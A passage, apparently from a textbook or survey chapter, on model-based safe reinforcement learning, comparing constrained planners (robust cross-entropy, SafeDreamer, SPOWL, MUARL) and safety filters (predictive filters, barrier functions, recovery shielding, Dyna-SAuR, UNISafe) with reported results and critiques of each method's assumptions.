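Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the constrained version to search over policies rather than action sequences. They had no model, so they ran each sampled policy to measure its reward and cost. On four simulated navigation problems, the method always found a policy that satisfied the constraint, while constrained policy optimization either needed many more samples or settled on a policy that violated it. On one of these problems, both algorithms also started from a safe policy and soon left the safe region, though the cross-entropy method returned faster. Without a model, every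 unsafe sample is a real violation, whereas a planner can discard thousands of unsafe action sequences inside a model without harm.

### When no sampled sequence is safe

Every action sequence sampled near an obstacle may lead to a predicted collision. When too few samples satisfy the constraint, Wen and Topcu ignore reward and keep the samples with the lowest cost. This moves the sampling distribution towards safer behaviour, and the method optimises reward again once enough samples are safe. For problems with several constraints, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks samples by the number of constraints they violate, then by the size of the violations, and then by reward.

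*LS3* (2021) instead relaxes the requirement when the search finds no acceptable plan. Its plans must satisfy a learned classifier of safe states, with a threshold that starts at 0.8. After each failed search, the algorithm multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and starts again, so the threshold is 0.41 after three failures.

These rules always give the agent an action to take, but the least dangerous of 500 sequences may still end in a collision. SafeMPC's reserve plan handles this problem better when the agent has a known fallback policy.

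### Judging plans with an ensemble

The 2020 paper *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, moved the constrained search into a learned model and made it pessimistic. Each network $b$ in an ensemble simulates its own trajectory $s^b$ under the same actions. The planner averages the predicted rewards but takes the worst predicted cost at every step:

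$$\hat J_c = \sum_{t} \beta^t \max_b\, c(s^b_{t+1}).$$

The cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so a plan has zero cost only if no network predicts an unsafe state. With a cost limit of zero, the discount $\beta$ does not affect which plans meet the limit, but it does affect which plan is chosen when none do. The experiments used $\beta = 0.4$, which gives a violation at the first step a cost of 1 and a violation at the fourth step a cost of 0.064. The planner therefore favors plans that postpone a violation, which leaves time to find a way to avoid it.

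Liu and colleagues argue that discarding unsafe plans works better than subtracting a large penalty from their reward. Suppose a robot must steer at least 25° to the left to avoid an obstacle, and each round of the search samples around the mean of the previous round's 12 highest-scoring samples, the elites. If only three samples are safe, with an average angle of 30°, a search that uses penalties also keeps nine unsafe samples, which average 10°. The new mean is 15°, so most samples in the next round will be unsafe too. A search that discards unsafe samples averages only the three safe ones, so its new mean is 30°.

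If only one sample is safe, refitting to it reduces the standard deviation to zero, and the search ends with that sample, however little reward it earns.

They tested the method on Safety Gym tasks in which a robot reaches goals while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. The robot observed the relative positions of nearby objects. The planner looked 8 steps ahead and simulated 500 sequences in each of up to 8 rounds, with four or five networks. A separate classifier learned which states were unsafe from data with a capped ratio of safe to unsafe examples. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs:

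| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with a penalty | Random search with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust method had 69% to 93% fewer violations than the penalised cross-entropy method but earned slightly less reward. On the first task, the planners converged after about 10,000 steps, including 5,000 random ones. A model-free algorithm with a cost penalty needed 4 million steps, or 400 times as many, although the paper gives the ratio as 40.

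All three planners used the same ensemble and cost classifier, so the table measures the benefit of discarding unsafe plans. It doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed, because none of the planners used just one network. The networks also shared the classifier, so their disagreement could not reveal the classifier's mistakes.

### A cost value at the end of the plan

A plan of 8 steps can be free of predicted violations and still lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The common remedy is a cost value $V_c(s)$, a learned estimate of all the cost that will follow state $s$. For a plan of $H$ steps, the planner calculates

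$$\hat J_c = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i\, \hat c_{t+i} + \gamma^H V_c(\hat s_{t+H}).$$

For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s might be 14 metres from a wall and need 12.5 metres to stop. A plan that keeps this speed for three steps of 0.1 seconds has no predicted collision, but it ends 11 metres from the wall, which is too close to stop. If a collision has a cost of 1, an accurate cost value for that final state is close to 1, so the planner rejects the plan and brakes immediately.

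The remedy depends on how accurate the cost value is. The usual training target for $V_c(s)$ is the observed cost plus $\gamma V_c(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state, so errors in one state's estimate spread to others. If 0.01 is added in error to every target and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimates end up too high by $0.01/(1-\gamma) = 1$. A three-step plan multiplies the final cost value by $\gamma^3 \approx 0.97$, so 97% of that error remains. If the cost value is too low in some states, the search will favour plans that end there.

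The cost value $V_c$ also doesn't match how the agent behaves. It normally estimates the cost of following the trained policy after the plan ends, but the agent will replan before then. If the policy is less safe than the planner, the estimate is too high even with perfect training.

A cost value can't replace the costs incurred along a plan. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that score a plan only by its final state. This score can mislead because the agent replans before reaching that state. Scoring the state at which the agent would replan solved the problem on two tasks, and adding up costs along the plan helped on a wider range of tasks.

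### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds costs to DreamerV3, the latent world model described earlier. It takes either camera images or a vector of sensor readings as input. It has three versions: one plans at every step, one adds a penalty based on a cost value to the planner, and one trains a policy inside the model and acts without planning.

The planner samples 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds. It averages each sequence's predicted cost per step, multiplies by the episode length, and compares the result with the budget. For a 1,000-step episode and a budget of 2, a sequence passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03. If enough sequences pass, the planner keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost. At the end it draws an action from the final distribution, so it may execute a sequence it has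 never simulated.

Huang and colleagues left the cost value out of the test so that its errors would not affect which plans count as safe. They acknowledge that the test can therefore miss dangers more than 15 steps away. To address this, the second version ranks the plans that pass by reward minus $\lambda$ times the long-term cost estimate, and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the costs of real episodes. It was more cautious than the first on PointGoal2, a task with many obstacles. As the algorithm is written, the cost value in this version is learned from the behaviour of a policy trained only for reward, which may explain some of the caution.

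The budget is 2 instead of 0 because the networks predict a small positive cost even in safe states. With a budget of 0, the planner could reject every plan.

On five image-based Safety Gymnasium tasks, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA after 2 million steps, at 94.3% lower cost. LAMBDA had the same budget of 2. That version also produced the results on two racing tasks, where the cost marks skidding wheels in Car-Racing and contact with barriers in FormulaOne:

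| Task | SafeDreamer: return | SafeDreamer: cost | DreamerV3: return | DreamerV3: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 763 | 0.04 | 775 | 580 |
| FormulaOne | 25.3 | 0.43 | 32.2 | 56.4 |

In a driving simulator, the model-based agent reached its destination in all ten test runs, with an average cost of 2.2. A model-free agent trained with a penalised reward reached it 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1.

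The comparison also included a planner that used the real simulator as its model, so its predictions were exact. It had no cost value and struggled to stay safe around dense or moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the missing cost value, although the planner also sampled only 150 sequences per round.

Several ablations of SafeDreamer concern how well its world model represents danger. Without the training term for reconstructing images, the cost did not fall. Enlarging the random part of the latent state lowered the cost, and giving unsafe examples more weight in the cost model's training also seemed to help. Latyshev and colleagues, by contrast, found that reconstruction did not improve safety. Their agent received sensor vectors that already contained obstacle positions, while SafeDreamer had to find the obstacles in images.

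SafeDreamer uses one world model and does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so its planner does not become more conservative when the model makes confident but wrong predictions about a plan.

### Comparing plans with the current policy

SPOWL, which Latyshev and colleagues proposed in June 2025, replaces the fixed limit with a comparison. It builds on TD-MPC2 and takes sensor vectors as input. For each decision, it simulates three-step action sequences, some from a trained safe policy and others from the planner's own distributions. At each step, it takes the highest prediction from several cost networks, and at the end it adds an average cost value.

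A sequence can become an elite only if its predicted reward is at least the average for the policy's sequences and its predicted cost is at most their average. If no sequence meets both conditions, the planner uses the policy's sequences. The agent then executes the planned action only if the value networks estimate that it is at least as good as the policy's action on both reward and cost.

Comparing plans with the policy makes the method less sensitive to errors in the cost value $V_c$. If $V_c$ is too high by 3 everywhere, a planner with a fixed cost limit of 1 rejects every plan, but the ranking of plans against the policy stays the same. The weakness is that a plan only has to be no worse than the policy, which is unsafe early in training.

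After 5 million steps, the average returns and costs per episode were:

| Task | SPOWL: return | SPOWL: cost | SafeDreamer: return | SafeDreamer: cost | TD-MPC2: return | TD-MPC2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
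| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

TD-MPC2 does not account for costs. SPOWL kept most of its reward on the easier tasks but lost half or more on PointGoal2 and PointButton1. Most of the SafeDreamer agents with zero cost had hardly learned the task.

The comparison probably understates SafeDreamer's performance. SafeDreamer couldn't collect data on AntGoal1 because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the ant's episodes can end sooner. Huang and colleagues had found that SafeDreamer, learning from images, matched DreamerV3's reward on PointGoal1. In the comparison with SPOWL, SafeDreamer had a lower average cost during training on five of the seven tasks, though this may be because an agent that makes little progress meets fewer obstacles.

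### Separate penalties for cost and uncertainty

SPOWL takes the highest of several cost predictions but does not estimate uncertainty about the dynamics. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a penalty for this uncertainty to the predicted cost and adjusts the penalty's size during training, but the penalty still uses up part of the safety budget.

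MUARL, the agent from *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives cost and uncertainty separate multipliers. A planner of this kind scores a plan by

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\hat r_t - \lambda_c\,\hat c_t - \lambda_u\, u_t\big),$$

where $u_t$ is the model's uncertainty, which MUARL obtains from its evidential output. The algorithm adjusts each multiplier separately during training. It can therefore become strict about predicted collisions while still tolerating some uncertainty, which an agent needs in order to learn.

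MUARL's search uses model predictive path integral control, a relative of the cross-entropy method. It averages all the sampled sequences with weights that grow exponentially with their scores, so bad plans have little influence. At a temperature of 1, scores of 10, 9 and 5 give weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalties. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler version with fixed weights of 5 for cost and 1 for ensemble variance. Under these weights, a plan with one predicted collision scores higher than a collision-free plan with the same variance if it earns more than 5 extra units of reward.

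On Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, MUARL satisfied the constraints more often and had lower total costs than model-free and other model-based methods, while achieving competitive reward. Estimating uncertainty added only modestly to the computation.

An uncertainty penalty is a poor substitute for a cost prediction. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested a simulated robot that used a laser scanner to move among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner scored each plan by its final distance from the goal plus a penalty. Without a penalty, 26% of episodes ended in a collision, and penalising ensemble disagreement raised this to 34%. Penalising plans whose predicted laser readings showed the robot close to obstacles reduced it to 1%. A penalty from a small network trained on past collisions reduced it to 14%.

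Wang found that the networks disagreed mostly in places away from obstacles, so the disagreement penalty pushed the robot towards predictable routes, some of which were narrow. The planner with this penalty had no term for predicted collisions, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from using both, as MUARL does.

### Planning at every step or training a policy

Planning needs far more computation to choose each action than a trained policy does. SafeDreamer's planner makes 45,000 model predictions per decision, and the robust cross-entropy planner makes up to 128,000 with four networks. A trained policy needs only one pass through a small network, because the agent did the simulation beforehand. Huang and colleagues added their trained policy for tasks where planning would be too slow. Limited computing time can also affect the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning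 for Collision Avoidance* (2017) used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on a real robot, to run in real time.

A planner can respond to changes sooner than a trained policy. If an engineer marks part of a building as forbidden, the planner can avoid it at the next step, whereas a policy that doesn't take the map as an input needs retraining. On PointButton1, where obstacles move, SafeDreamer's planner earned more reward than its trained policy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the planner predicting the movements as they happen.

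Policies can learn manoeuvres that a short search is unlikely to find. On PointPush1, SafeDreamer's trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, which the planners rarely discovered. LAMBDA's trained policy also did much better than a short-horizon planner without critics. In SPOWL's ablations, the policy alone learned faster on the four-legged DoggoGoal1 task, while planning alone was better on PointGoal1 and reduced training costs on PointPush1. The full method, which chose the planned action more than 60% of the time, did better than either.

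Both approaches are vulnerable to model exploitation, but in different ways. A planner runs a new search in every state, so it can exploit a model error that exists only in that state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that extreme actions can be a sign that a planner is relying on the model in regions without data, and recommends checking ensemble disagreement and limiting the actions. If the planner uses learned values, the search can exploit errors in those too. Evers, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses disagreement to make return estimates harder to exploit and argues that planning depth should also depend on uncertainty.

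A policy uses one set of weights to choose actions in every state, which makes an isolated model error harder to exploit. But training uses far more simulated experience than a single search, so the policy can adapt thoroughly to a recurring error, such as a driving model that overestimates grip in every corner. After new data correct the model, the policy still drives too fast until the agent retrains it. A planner uses the corrected model at its next decision.

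## Safety filters built from learned dynamics

SafeMPC and the other planners choose the agent's actions themselves. A safety filter leaves that choice to a neural-network policy, a planner or a human driver, and steps in only when the proposed action could leave the system with no safe way to continue. If $a^{\text{prop}}$ is the proposal in state $s$, the ideal filter solves

$$\min_a \|a - a^{\text{prop}}\| \quad \text{subject to: a safe continuation exists after taking } a \text{ in } s.$$

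If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter requires no information about the task, so one filter can serve many policies, and an engineer who wants a guarantee needs to verify only the filter. Most filters constrain every state, as the safe-set methods do. The main difficulty is showing that a safe continuation exists when the dynamics model is learned from data.

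### Predictive safety filters

The most direct way to show that a safe continuation exists is to compute one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, do this with a predictive safety filter. At every instant it searches for a plan of $N$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. It predicts the states with the model's mean, and the plan must meet three conditions:

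- Every planned state and action stays within its limits, with a margin that grows along the plan.
- The model's uncertainty stays below a threshold at every planned step.
- The last state lies in a terminal safe set with a known fallback policy, as in SafeMPC.

If such a plan exists, the agent executes its first action. If none exists, the filter searches from the current state for a plan of $N-1$ steps. With a perfect model this search must succeed, because the rest of the previous plan is a solution. At the next time step the filter searches for an $N$-step plan again and, if that fails, for a plan of $N-2$ steps. After the $N$-step search has failed $N$ times in a row, the system has reached the terminal set, and the fallback policy takes over.

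With an imperfect model, the system will have drifted off the previous plan, and the margins leave room to correct this. At step $i$ of a plan, the filter tightens each limit by the fraction

$$m_i = m_1\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}},$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could bring the system back to a planned trajectory. A state that was the fifth step of the old plan becomes the fourth step of the new one, where the margin is smaller. The difference is the room available for the drift.

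In their experiment, an agent had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°, which left only 5° for overshoot. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30° of the bottom, where applying no force is safe. With $m_1 = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the margin is 20% at the tenth step, which lowers the 185° limit to 149°. At the twentieth and last step, the margin is 38%, which shrinks the terminal set to within 18.6° of the bottom. By step 58, the margin would exceed 100% and no state would be admissible, so these settings rule out much longer plans.

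The initial data covered only positions near the bottom. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds, the agent swung the pendulum up without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning algorithm broke the limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any choice of $m_1$, the filter keeps the system safe at all times with the desired probability if the model error is small enough and a plan exists at the start. The theorem gives no practical value for this error bound. They suggest finding one by simulation, lowering the permitted uncertainty until every simulated run stays within the limits. In the pendulum experiment, they required the standard deviations of the two state variables to sum to at most 0.02. This amounts to a multiplier $\beta$ of 1, well below what the GP theorem would require.

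If the model error is larger than the margins allow, the shorter plan may not exist either, and the filter then cannot return an action. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can cause this failure. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution. Its solution steers the system back towards the states where the original filter works, though the system may violate its constraints in the meantime.

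### Barrier functions

Planning many steps ahead at every instant is slow. A barrier function reduces the test to a single step. It is a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it, such as the distance to a wall. The filter accepts an action only if

$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(s_t),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The system may then use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining safety margin in one step. If $b$ starts positive and every step passes the test, it never becomes negative.

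With a learned model, the filter replaces the next value of $b$ with the lowest value that the model's error band allows. Consider a robot one metre from a wall, on a floor that slopes towards it. The action $a$ is the distance the robot drives towards the wall in one step. The model predicts that it will also slide 0.05 metres, with an error of up to $\beta\sigma = 0.1$ metres. With $b$ equal to the distance and $\alpha = 0.3$, the test is

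$$1 - a - 0.05 - 0.1 \ge 0.7, \quad\text{so}\quad a \le 0.15.$$

The filter leaves a proposed move of 0.1 metres unchanged and shortens one of 0.4 metres to 0.15 metres. If more data reduced the error to 0.02 metres, the robot could drive up to 0.23 metres. At 0.4 metres from the wall, the original error band would give $a \le -0.03$, so the robot would have to back away. If it could only drive forwards, no action would pass the test within half a metre of the wall.

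Distance to the wall alone is a poor barrier function for a car, because a car can't stop instantly. A better choice is that distance minus the braking distance. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, 14 metres from the wall, with a true maximum deceleration of 4 m/s², the barrier function equals $14 - 12.5 = 1.5$ metres. A designer who believed the car could brake at 5 m/s² would get 4 metres. The error band on the next state does not correct this mistake, because the mistake is in the barrier function $b$ itself. The designer must therefore supply a barrier function for which a suitable action always exists, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the agent is supposed to learn.

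### When the effect of an action is uncertain

Many robots are control-affine, meaning that the next state depends linearly on the action once the current state is known:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t.$$

Earlier barrier methods often treated $g$ as known and learned only a correction that depends on the state. This fails when, for example, the assumed mass is wrong. If a designer believes that a quadrotor weighs 0.8 kg and it weighs 1 kg, the model overestimates the acceleration from any thrust by 25%, and a correction that doesn't depend on thrust cannot remove this error.

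*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns corrections to both $f$ and $g$. Its model is a weighted sum of 100 random sine and cosine functions of the state, with the terms for $g$ multiplied by the action. The weights have a closed-form solution. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the filter only has to solve a small convex problem, which took 0.38 milliseconds on a cart with a pole and 0.44 milliseconds on a quadrotor. A version whose model lacked this structure took about seven times as long.

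The filter then requires $b(\hat s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(s_t) + S$. The margin $S$ comes from conformal prediction, which sets it from the model's recent errors in predicting the barrier condition. Zhou and colleagues aimed for a margin that covers 98% of the errors. A planner proposes the actions using a model drawn at random from the plausible ones, which encourages exploration, and the filter corrects them. The table gives the share of 100 simulated training runs without a single violation:

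| | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier filter without the margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier filter with the margin | 100% | 98% |

The violations without the margin were small. The lowest value of $b$ in a run averaged −0.013 for the cart and −0.029 for the quadrotor, on a scale where the safest state has a value of 1. One would expect small violations from an agent that operates right at the limit with a slightly wrong model.

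Zhou and colleagues present the 98% share of safe runs as matching their target, but the target applies to each step. If errors exceeded the margin independently in 2% of steps, only 13% of 100-step runs would have no such error. Most of these errors do no harm, since some make the prediction too pessimistic and the others usually occur when $b$ is well above zero. The high share of safe runs is therefore a simulation result that the theorem does not imply. $S$ is also the same for every state and action at a given moment, so it does not grow when the agent proposes an unfamiliar action.

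### Exploring when no action passes

If the error band is wide, a barrier filter may find no acceptable action. Most methods then need a fallback policy, but Capone and colleagues collect data to update the model instead. They use GPs to model both $f$ and $g$, and work in continuous time, where the filter tests how fast $b$ is changing. As long as some action passes the test under the worst case in the error band, the filter picks the passing action closest to the proposed one. When none passes, it picks the action that could increase $b$ the most under the best case. The agent applies this action briefly, measures the result, updates the model and tests again.

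Either the optimistic action really does move the system away from danger, or the measurement shows that it doesn't and the next choice will be better informed. Capone and colleagues prove that a finite number of measurements is enough for some action to pass the test again. The filter asks for a small reserve from the start, so the system is still some way from the boundary when exploration begins. It stays safe if the measurements come fast enough. For example, if the reserve is 0.2 metres, the system moves at up to 10 m/s and learning takes 100 measurements, each may take at most 0.2 milliseconds. (The theorem as printed has this inequality the wrong way round, but the accompanying text calls for fast sampling.)

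The method needs a valid barrier function with some slack, a limit on the system's speed and an RKHS norm bound, which is hard to obtain, but it needs no fallback policy or initial model of how the controls act. In simulation, a car with adaptive cruise control recovered a certifiable action after about 6 seconds and a quadrotor after about 2, both without violations. The simulations used measurements taken every 0.01 milliseconds, an interval thousands of times shorter than Dubied and colleagues' GP planner needs for one iteration. At lower sampling rates the method sometimes failed, although less often than exploring with random actions.

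### Recovery shielding

When a backup controller is available, the filter can simulate it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the agent can take one action from its learned policy and then return to a known safe region within $N$ steps under the backup controller. Before each action, the shield uses GPs to predict this recovery as a sequence of normal distributions and draws an ellipsoid around each one. If all the ellipsoids avoid the forbidden states and the last one lies inside the safe region, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over for that step, without trying to minimize the change to the proposed action.

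The safe region surrounds an equilibrium, such as a pole standing upright. The linear backup controller pushes the system back in proportion to its deviation from the equilibrium. To certify the region, a reachability program applies this controller repeatedly and computes sets that contain every state the system could reach under any permitted disturbance. It searches for the largest region that the system never leaves. This calculation requires a dynamics model before the GPs have any data, and Goodall assumes that the controller and its region are given. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the controller came from the simulator's equations.

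If each recovery has a failure probability of at most 0.0001, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. However, the ellipsoids are too small to guarantee the 0.0001 bound. Goodall sizes them so that a single linear constraint has a 0.0001 chance of being violated at a single step. With ten constraints and a recovery of 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 10%. The predictions also use moment matching, which treats model errors at successive steps as independent.

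The shield worked well once the GPs had enough data, but violations occurred early in training, when the GPs were still inaccurate. At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in five runs on each of ten simulated tasks, while constrained policy optimization violated the constraints on eight of the tasks. On one cart-and-pole task, the shield greatly reduced the return. The agent earned 30.7, compared with 65.1 with a shield that used the exact dynamics and 171 for an agent that was safe only 81% of the time. On Hopper, the shield overrode the policy at every step, and the robot stood still, earning 1,000 points for not falling.

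### Dyna-SAuR

As in Hopper, the certified region for a walking robot may be too small to be useful. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent learn the filter instead. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts from a definition of failure and a set of recorded transitions, and trains the filter entirely inside an ensemble model. It needs neither a fallback policy nor a barrier function.

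The filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and allows those on one side, $w^\top a \ge \theta$. For control-affine systems a boundary of this shape is enough. A neural network chooses the boundary in each state by outputting a vector $u$ of length less than 1, from which

$$w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad \theta = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1.$$

The direction of $u$ determines which side is allowed, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. Suppose the only action is a force between −1 and 1. An output of 0.1 allows every force above −0.8, an output of 0.5 allows only forces to the right, and an output of −0.9 allows only leftward forces of at least 0.8. The agent executes the allowed action closest to the one it proposed.

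To train this network, Eisele and colleagues define a "certain set" of state-action pairs where the model is reliable. They use Infoprop to measure reliability by how much information is lost in one step because the ensemble's models disagree. The filter earns 1 point for each simulated step that is both safe and inside the certain set. If a step is unsafe or outside the set, the rollout ends and the filter loses 100 points, so uncertainty is penalized as heavily as a safety violation. A small penalty on the length of $u$ discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

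The filter has to be trained on the full range of actions a policy might propose, so half the rollouts use the current policy with added noise and the other half use noise alone. Many rollouts start shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter still needs training, or in high-reward states, where unnecessary caution would do the most harm.

One iteration of the algorithm has three stages:

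1. The agent fits the ensemble to all the real data.
2. It trains a new filter in the model until simulated episodes stop getting longer.
3. It trains a new policy behind the filter, using the model and 40,000 steps in the real environment, and adds the new data to the record.

The new data make the model reliable in more places, so the certain set grows and the next filter can permit more actions. Eisele and colleagues tested whether predictions inside the certain set are accurate by comparing five successive models from one cart-and-pole run with the true dynamics. On the two slices of the state space they examined, every prediction inside the set was within 0.01 of the true next state. The set was conservative, since the region of accurate predictions was considerably larger.

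The experiments used two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal at 4.1 metres on a track that ended at 4.8, without tilting the pole by more than 24°. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors had to walk without falling or jumping too high. The comparison included PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free agent with an adjustable penalty on cost; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting with the environment; and an Infoprop agent with no safety mechanism.

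Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than any of them, with at most one per seed on CartPole. It earned the highest return of the three safe methods on CartPole and matched PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. The Infoprop agent earned more on both tasks, which gives some idea of how much safety reduces return.

On CartPole, the initial data were far from the goal, and returns rose gradually as the certain set expanded towards it. On Walker, the set expanded less and the return soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list slow expansion in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation.

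The failure counts exclude any failures during initial data collection. CartPole needed 30,000 recorded interactions and Walker needed 4 million, as many as in 100 iterations of the algorithm. Walker needs so many because the filter has to evaluate half of a six-dimensional action space in every state, and the data must cover those actions densely. The data came from a stabilising controller with noise added and every second action replaced by a random one, and nothing enforced the safety constraints. The baselines received the same number of uncounted interactions, so the comparison is fair. But collecting 4 million interactions on a real walking robot could do more damage than the filter later prevents.

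The filter's boundary had to be parameterized carefully. A network that output $w$ and $\theta$ directly never learned a reliable filter, because many different outputs give the same boundary and others give boundaries that never cross the action space. Training is also slow, taking 40 minutes for one CartPole filter and 7 hours for one Walker filter.

### Filters for robots that use cameras

Some failures are hard to express in terms of positions and speeds, such as a tower of blocks falling over. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build a filter called UNISafe on a latent world model of the Dreamer type. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for failures. The filter then learns a safety value

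$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state after action $a$. This is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe. If the margins along the best path are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the value is 0.3. When a proposed action leads to a state whose value is too low, the robot executes the action with the highest safety value instead.

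The world model can make this value far too optimistic. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car driving into a forbidden zone that never appeared in the training data, where the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place outside the zone. The predicted state resembles the training data, so a test of the state alone would miss the error.

UNISafe therefore tests each transition with an ensemble of small networks that predict the next latent state. If their predictions disagree too much, the transition counts as a failure, even if the classifier does not flag it. Disagreement is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which leaves out noise that all the networks predict. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold from held-out recordings.

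The extra test matters most when the data contain few failures. When trained only on 1,000 safe recordings of the car, a filter without the test classified safe and unsafe states no better than chance (a balanced accuracy of 0.50), while UNISafe reached 0.84. Adding 500 random drives to the data raised both to 0.97.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

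| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With the spread of the networks' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With UNISafe's measure | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The simple spread of means gave the fewest failures, but it also stopped the robot from finishing more than a quarter of its attempts, so a filter's failure rate is hard to judge without its success rate.

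In the hardware test, a Franka arm with two cameras had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. Its model was trained on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with the filter based only on labelled failures. The replays don't test whether the robot could still complete the task, because the recorded actions did not adapt to the filter's changes, and a filter that froze the arm would also have kept the tower standing. In a separate trial, a person steered the arm, and UNISafe let them tilt and pull blocks freely while correcting erratic movements.

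### What remains when the model is wrong

These filters guarantee safety only while the model's errors stay within the assumed limits. When the errors exceed those limits, a filter can approve a fatal action without warning. For example, if the model overestimates how hard a car can brake, the filter can let the car approach a wall too fast to stop, as could a planner that used the same model.

A separately certified fallback region limits the damage from model errors. Inside that region, Goodall's backup controller keeps the system safe whatever the GPs predict, and when the predictions are very uncertain, the shield keeps the agent there. The danger comes from wrong predictions with low uncertainty, because they let the agent leave the region without a way back. Dyna-SAuR and UNISafe have no such region. Their safe behaviour is learned by a network in the model, so a model error can make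 both the safety test and the response wrong.

UNISafe's conformal threshold limits how often the filter raises a false alarm on familiar transitions, but not how many dangerous unfamiliar ones it misses. Seo and colleagues state that the filter does not formally guarantee safety. They add a rule that the robot halts and asks for help if even the safest action leads to a transition with too much disagreement. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is suitable for a robot arm on a table but not for a quadrotor in flight, which would fall.

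Training a policy behind a filter also brings back model exploitation, because the policy tends to find high-reward states where the filter allows unsafe actions.

### How a filter changes what the policy learns

Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a system combined with its filter as a new system that is safe under any input, so any learning algorithm can train on it. But this training does little to make the policy itself safe. One metre from the wall, the robot on the sloping floor drives 0.15 metres whether its policy proposes 0.15, 0.4 or 1 metre. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn which of them is safe. When Goodall ran the learned policies without the shield, they were still unsafe at the end of training, even though the simulated training had withheld all reward after the first unsafe step.

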